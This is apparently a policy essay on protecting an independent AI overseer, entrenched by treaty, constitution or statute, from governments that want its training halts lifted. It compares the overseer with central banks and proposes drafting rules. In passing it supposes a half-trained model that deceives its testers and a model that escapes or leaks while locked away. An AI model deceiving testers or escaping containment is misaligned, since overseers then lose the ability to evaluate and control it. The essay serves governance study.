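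Treaties do best in the first three rows, but all three cases come from the EU, where a court outside the country can rule against a national government. The Ottawa Convention has no such court. An AI treaty without one would give the overseer little more protection than a slow amendment procedure.

Constitutions have a mixed record because the people who want to override a protection often help change or interpret the text. In the United States, the Supreme Court read the Constitution as forbidding protection that a statute had given. Unless the Court reverses itself, restoring that protection would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states.

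If an AI overseer's mandate excludes military systems, the overseer can't restrict what the army builds, whether the mandate is in a treaty or a regulation. The ability to defy the overseer depends mostly on whether officials and company staff go along with the defiance.

### Thirty days to lift a halt

Suppose an overseer halts a company's training run because the half-trained model has begun to deceive its testers. The government believes a rival country is months ahead and wants the run to resume within 30 days. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, and a 30-day halt would use up about a seventh of that lead, so the government's hurry is understandable.

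If a US statute created the overseer, the president could get a halt lifted within a week. Even if Congress put one person in charge and allowed dismissal only for misconduct, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* makes that protection unenforceable. The president could ask for the halt to end on day 1, fire the head on day 2 and, if the law allows an acting head, have that person sign off on ending it by day 3. Someone might sue over the decision to end the halt, but a judge would have to intervene within days, against a claim of national security.

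A five-member commission that needs four votes to lift a halt could resist a president for longer, because firing the members who object would leave too few to reach four votes. Export controls would not help the president either, since they can stop a model but cannot cancel another body's halt. The president would need either new appointments, which require the Senate's approval, or a new law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the FRONTIER Act, describes seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill as fast, and an introduced bill still has much to go through before it becomes law. But Congress can act much faster when legislators are frightened, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks.

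Under **an EU-style treaty**, the overseer is protected by a ban on instructions, like the one in Article 130, and by a court, with no exclusion for security. The government cannot dismiss the overseer's head, and it cannot amend the treaty in time. In 2011 EU leaders took 99 days to adopt a treaty change they all wanted, and most of the ratifying had not yet begun. The government could ask the court to suspend the halt, but in the Latvian case the first interim order came more than three months after the governor sued.

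On day 30 the halt would therefore very probably still be lawful, but it is less certain that the chips would still be idle. The data centre is on the government's territory, and a minister could tell the company to carry on and promise to pay any fine. The court might not rule until after the run had finished. Other members could shut the company out of their markets, which would worry the company, but a government that thinks it is losing a race for survival may accept that consequence.

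If a constitution lets the executive declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then rule by decree, the executive could suspend the overseer's halt in the first week. Judges might later find this unlawful, but the British ruling on the detention of terrorism suspects came more than three years after the September 11 attacks. Judges who followed that ruling would accept that there was an emergency but ask why a rival's lead required this run to resume. The executive would find that harder to show than that the rival is dangerous.

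Under a narrower clause like Germany's, another country's progress in a laboratory might not count as an emergency. The government would have to persuade parliament first, and could probably do that within 30 days only if the opposition was frightened too.

Under a treaty with a withdrawal clause, the government gives notice on day 1 and stays formally bound well past day 30. Finke's proposed notice period of four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years. But a government can suspend its obligations at once, as the United States did under the INF Treaty. The other parties could protest. If they have no court and no control over the chips, the government resumes training that week.

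### Why entrench an overseer at all?

Political support for regulating AI has changed a lot in a few years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI safety summit, and that the US government later opposed American states' attempts to regulate them. By December 2026, Congress had three bills that would let the government block a model. An overseer whose powers depend on an ordinary majority could gain and lose them several times in a decade.

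Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot block them, has even less protection because it has no basis in legislation. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security, and nothing would replace it if it lost political support.

Under a treaty, a government that changed its mind about the overseer would have to persuade the other governments. This requirement protects the overseer less when all the governments share the same fear, as the unanimity arithmetic shows, but here they might not. A country without a leading AI company gains little when a halt is lifted, and could suffer as much as anyone if the model does serious harm. Such countries would be good holders of a veto, but for the same reason, countries with leading AI companies will hesitate to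 give them one.

A court outside the government also helps protect an overseer. The judges who put Latvia's central bank governor back in office did not depend on Latvia for their jobs. An overseer's head who expects a similar ruling has less reason to give in early to pressure.

Officials also find it easier to refuse a minister when they can point to a text. The ECB refused the Commission's request over Ukraine by citing the treaty's flat ban on central bank lending to governments. An AI overseer told only to "prevent unacceptable risk" would have nothing so definite to cite. If the text said that a halted run may not resume until the model passes the test it failed, the overseer could cite that rule when refusing. This benefit therefore depends on having a specific rule, and it's hard to write specific rules about AI that stay sensible.

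### How an AI overseer differs from a central bank

The ECB could block its part of the Ukraine plan by doing nothing, but an AI overseer usually has to stop people who already have the chips, and it has to find out what they are doing. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and that skilled testers are the scarcest resource. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a rule requiring models to pass a test before release binds only to the extent that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, has the staff and tools to keep up.

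An overseer's independence also depends on its funding. A draft House bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), after which Congress would have to decide on funding again. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, funds itself from the interest on the securities it holds. No AI overseer has a similar income, though a levy on computing companies might come close.

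Formal power can also have little effect in practice. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, recalls how OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and the board was being replaced. The board did not control anything the company needed to keep operating.

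The best reply to all this is to give the overseer control of something physical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions remote switches and locks on chips, as well as moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if a member withdrew. A government that wanted to resume training would then need somebody else's cooperation, as Euroclear would have needed the ECB's. It's hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to this today.

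#### Nobody agrees on how to measure safety

Inflation has an official monthly figure that anyone can compare with the ECB's 2% target. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing advanced AI. Models outgrow the benchmarks, the results have unreported uncertainties, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the company changes the model.

In Finke's example, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make one AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people managed all ten within five days. An overseer that had certified the system after the first round would have been proved wrong within a week. A panel of experts would not settle the matter either. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts to produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

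This weakens the overseer in court and in public. The problem is smaller if the legal rule concerns something countable, such as the amount of computing in a training run, but such a rule measures danger less accurately. Finke calls this a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Judges can also review the procedure instead of the forecast, which should catch a careless halt but not one that followed proper procedure and relied on a bad test.

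#### Secret evidence

Latvia lost its case because it gave the judges no evidence to support its accusations. A government that wants to lift a halt would say that its spies have seen the rival's model and that disclosing the evidence would expose those spies. The overseer's own test results may also be too sensitive to publish.

Closed hearings, which Article 348 TFEU already allows in some cases, are a partial answer, though judges in them will probably defer to the security services more often than they should. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearance that would use intelligence to improve the tests without letting the government write them. MIRI's draft agreement lets the head of the technical body publish details of its tests if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That clause is worth copying, because an overseer that can't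 explain itself in public loses much of its protection.

#### A fixed text ages quickly

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models because lawmakers had based the thresholds on the characteristics of earlier models. The reasoning models owed much of their ability to extra training at a later stage. Ball would regulate companies rather than models, because companies change more slowly.

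MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that continued, after three years a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model that would have needed 27 times as many when the cap was set. The draft bans research into better methods partly for this reason.

A treaty can entrench who decides and leave thresholds to a simpler procedure. An opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima warns that "Constitutions are not technology roadmaps", which is a good reason to keep thresholds out of the entrenched text. In the EU's ESCB Statute, the rules on market operations are much easier to change than the guarantee of independence. MIRI's draft lets the technical body revise definitions and methods unless a member of the council vetoes the change.

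A government that can't weaken the overseer's independence could instead target the flexible part, pressing for higher thresholds until hardly any model counts as dangerous. One remedy is to let the overseer lower a threshold alone but require a large majority of members to raise it.

#### Entrenchment takes years

Greece's governing party has proposed a constitutional clause that would require AI to serve individual freedom and the wellbeing of society, according to The Press Project's *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles*. The clause sets out a principle without creating an overseer, but even that is taking a long time. The changes must pass votes in two successive parliaments, according to AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026).

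Prime Minister Mitsotakis announced the revision of Greece's constitution in February 2026. According to Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, no proposal won 180 of the 300 votes in the current parliament, so each will need 180 in the next one, after an election. Mareta also objects that the governing party is using the revision to entrench its own programme. Similarly, a government close to its AI companies could entrench a weak overseer that its successors would struggle to strengthen.

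The ECB opened ten years after the Delors committee was formed. AI has changed so fast that an overseer that takes ten years to set up may come too late to matter. Hashim and colleagues think even the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect is a very long wait.

Starting with a statute and entrenching it later seems sensible. The Bundesbank worked under an ordinary law for 35 years before governments signed a treaty that gave the ECB the same kind of independence. A few years of public test results and explained decisions would also show which parts of the overseer's design should be permanent. The risk is that the government overrides the overseer before it has stronger protection.

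### What if the overseer is wrong?

The rival may really be months ahead, and the halted model may be harmless. An overseer that nobody can overrule would then be doing its country serious harm because of a bad test. A central bank that keeps interest rates too high also does damage, but it can cut them at its next meeting, and no foreign power gains a decisive weapon in the meantime.

How sure a government should be that the halt is a mistake before lifting it depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose an unnecessary halt does 1 unit of harm and lifting a justified halt does *k* units. The government should then lift the halt only if the probability that it is a mistake is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 20, the threshold is about 95%. If the government thinks that losing the race would be as bad as the accident, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

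The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where people disagree. Two officials could agree on everything in a test report and still disagree about the halt because one fears the rival more than the model. The overseer has no special expertise in foreign threats, while the government has little expertise in AI testing and has political reasons to want the run to continue.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that regulators should get wide discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that the leading AI developers are such a case. Even if that is correct, a regulator with wide discretion can still make bad decisions. That risk is a better argument for a way to correct mistakes than for leaving the overseer unprotected, because an overseer that the government can dismiss will also make mistakes, including giving in to government pressure.

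Voters also have a claim to a say over an AI overseer. The democratic objection to the ECB is stronger against a body that decides how much danger a whole society should accept.

### An override that everyone can see

A treaty or constitution could protect the overseer and still let the government lawfully set aside a particular decision. Britain and Canada have clauses that let the government override their central banks in this way. For an AI overseer, the head of government might have to sign the override order personally and announce it within a day. The government could give its reasons to a court and a parliamentary committee, in secret if necessary. The order would lapse after 28 days unless parliament renewed it, and the overseer's staff would keep their jobs and stay on site.

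In the 30-day example, the government could resume training on day 1 without dismissing anyone or breaking the treaty, but it would have to say publicly that it was overruling the safety tests. By day 28 it would need a majority in parliament, and the overseer could tell members what it had seen since training resumed.

The time limit works less well for AI than for central banking, because a bad interest rate ends when the order lapses but a model trained during those 28 days still exists. The clause should so allow only the step the government says it needs. It might permit training but not release or military use, and require the company to lock the model away under the overseer's control if parliament votes no. Locking it away would work only if the model had not already escaped or leaked.

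Critics will raise two serious worries about an override clause. The first is that governments are more likely to override a decision when a clause lets them. A government would probably use this one more readily than Britain's or Canada's, because ministers fear an AI race more than an interest rate. The second is that the overseer might begin to avoid halts that it expects the government to lift.

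But governments may still look for a way around a text that has no override clause, as Ukraine showed, and Finke expects states to break an AI agreement more readily if it leaves them too little sovereignty. A visible override at least leaves the overseer in place to object, and people outside the government can see that it was used. On balance the clause seems worth having if the government must publish any override order, but the overseer would be better off without it if the government can keep the order secret.

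### Which drafting choices matter most

The scope of the mandate comes first, because a government that can rely on a security exclusion never needs to override the overseer. Leading military powers may refuse to sign a treaty without such an exclusion. A narrower one could keep designs and test results secret while still letting cleared inspectors stop a dangerous run. A court should settle any dispute over whether the exclusion covers a project, and the halt should stay in force until it rules.

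The law should also cover what happens when nobody acts. A halt should continue until someone with the authority to lift it does so, and an empty seat should never count as consent. In the American example, this kind of default slowed the president down, while for-cause protection did not. Such a rule is easy to write, and an ordinary statute can include it.

An AI overseer's control over chips or computing power probably matters more than whether a treaty, constitution or statute protects the overseer, but that control is also the hardest thing to obtain. Without it, the overseer depends on the company and the government choosing to obey, which may be enough in a country where they usually do.

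A court should have to approve the removal of an AI overseer's head in advance, as it does for members of the ECB's Executive Board, because the overseer could lose a crucial decision if its head were out of office for even a week. The same rule should cover deputies and acting heads, since a government that can't replace the head may try to choose the stand-in.

Drafters should put these rules and the overseer's funding in the part that is hard to change. The tests and thresholds belong in the part that is easier to change, but loosening them should require meeting the tighter conditions. A treaty also needs a court and a notice period during which existing halts remain in force, even for a country that is leaving.
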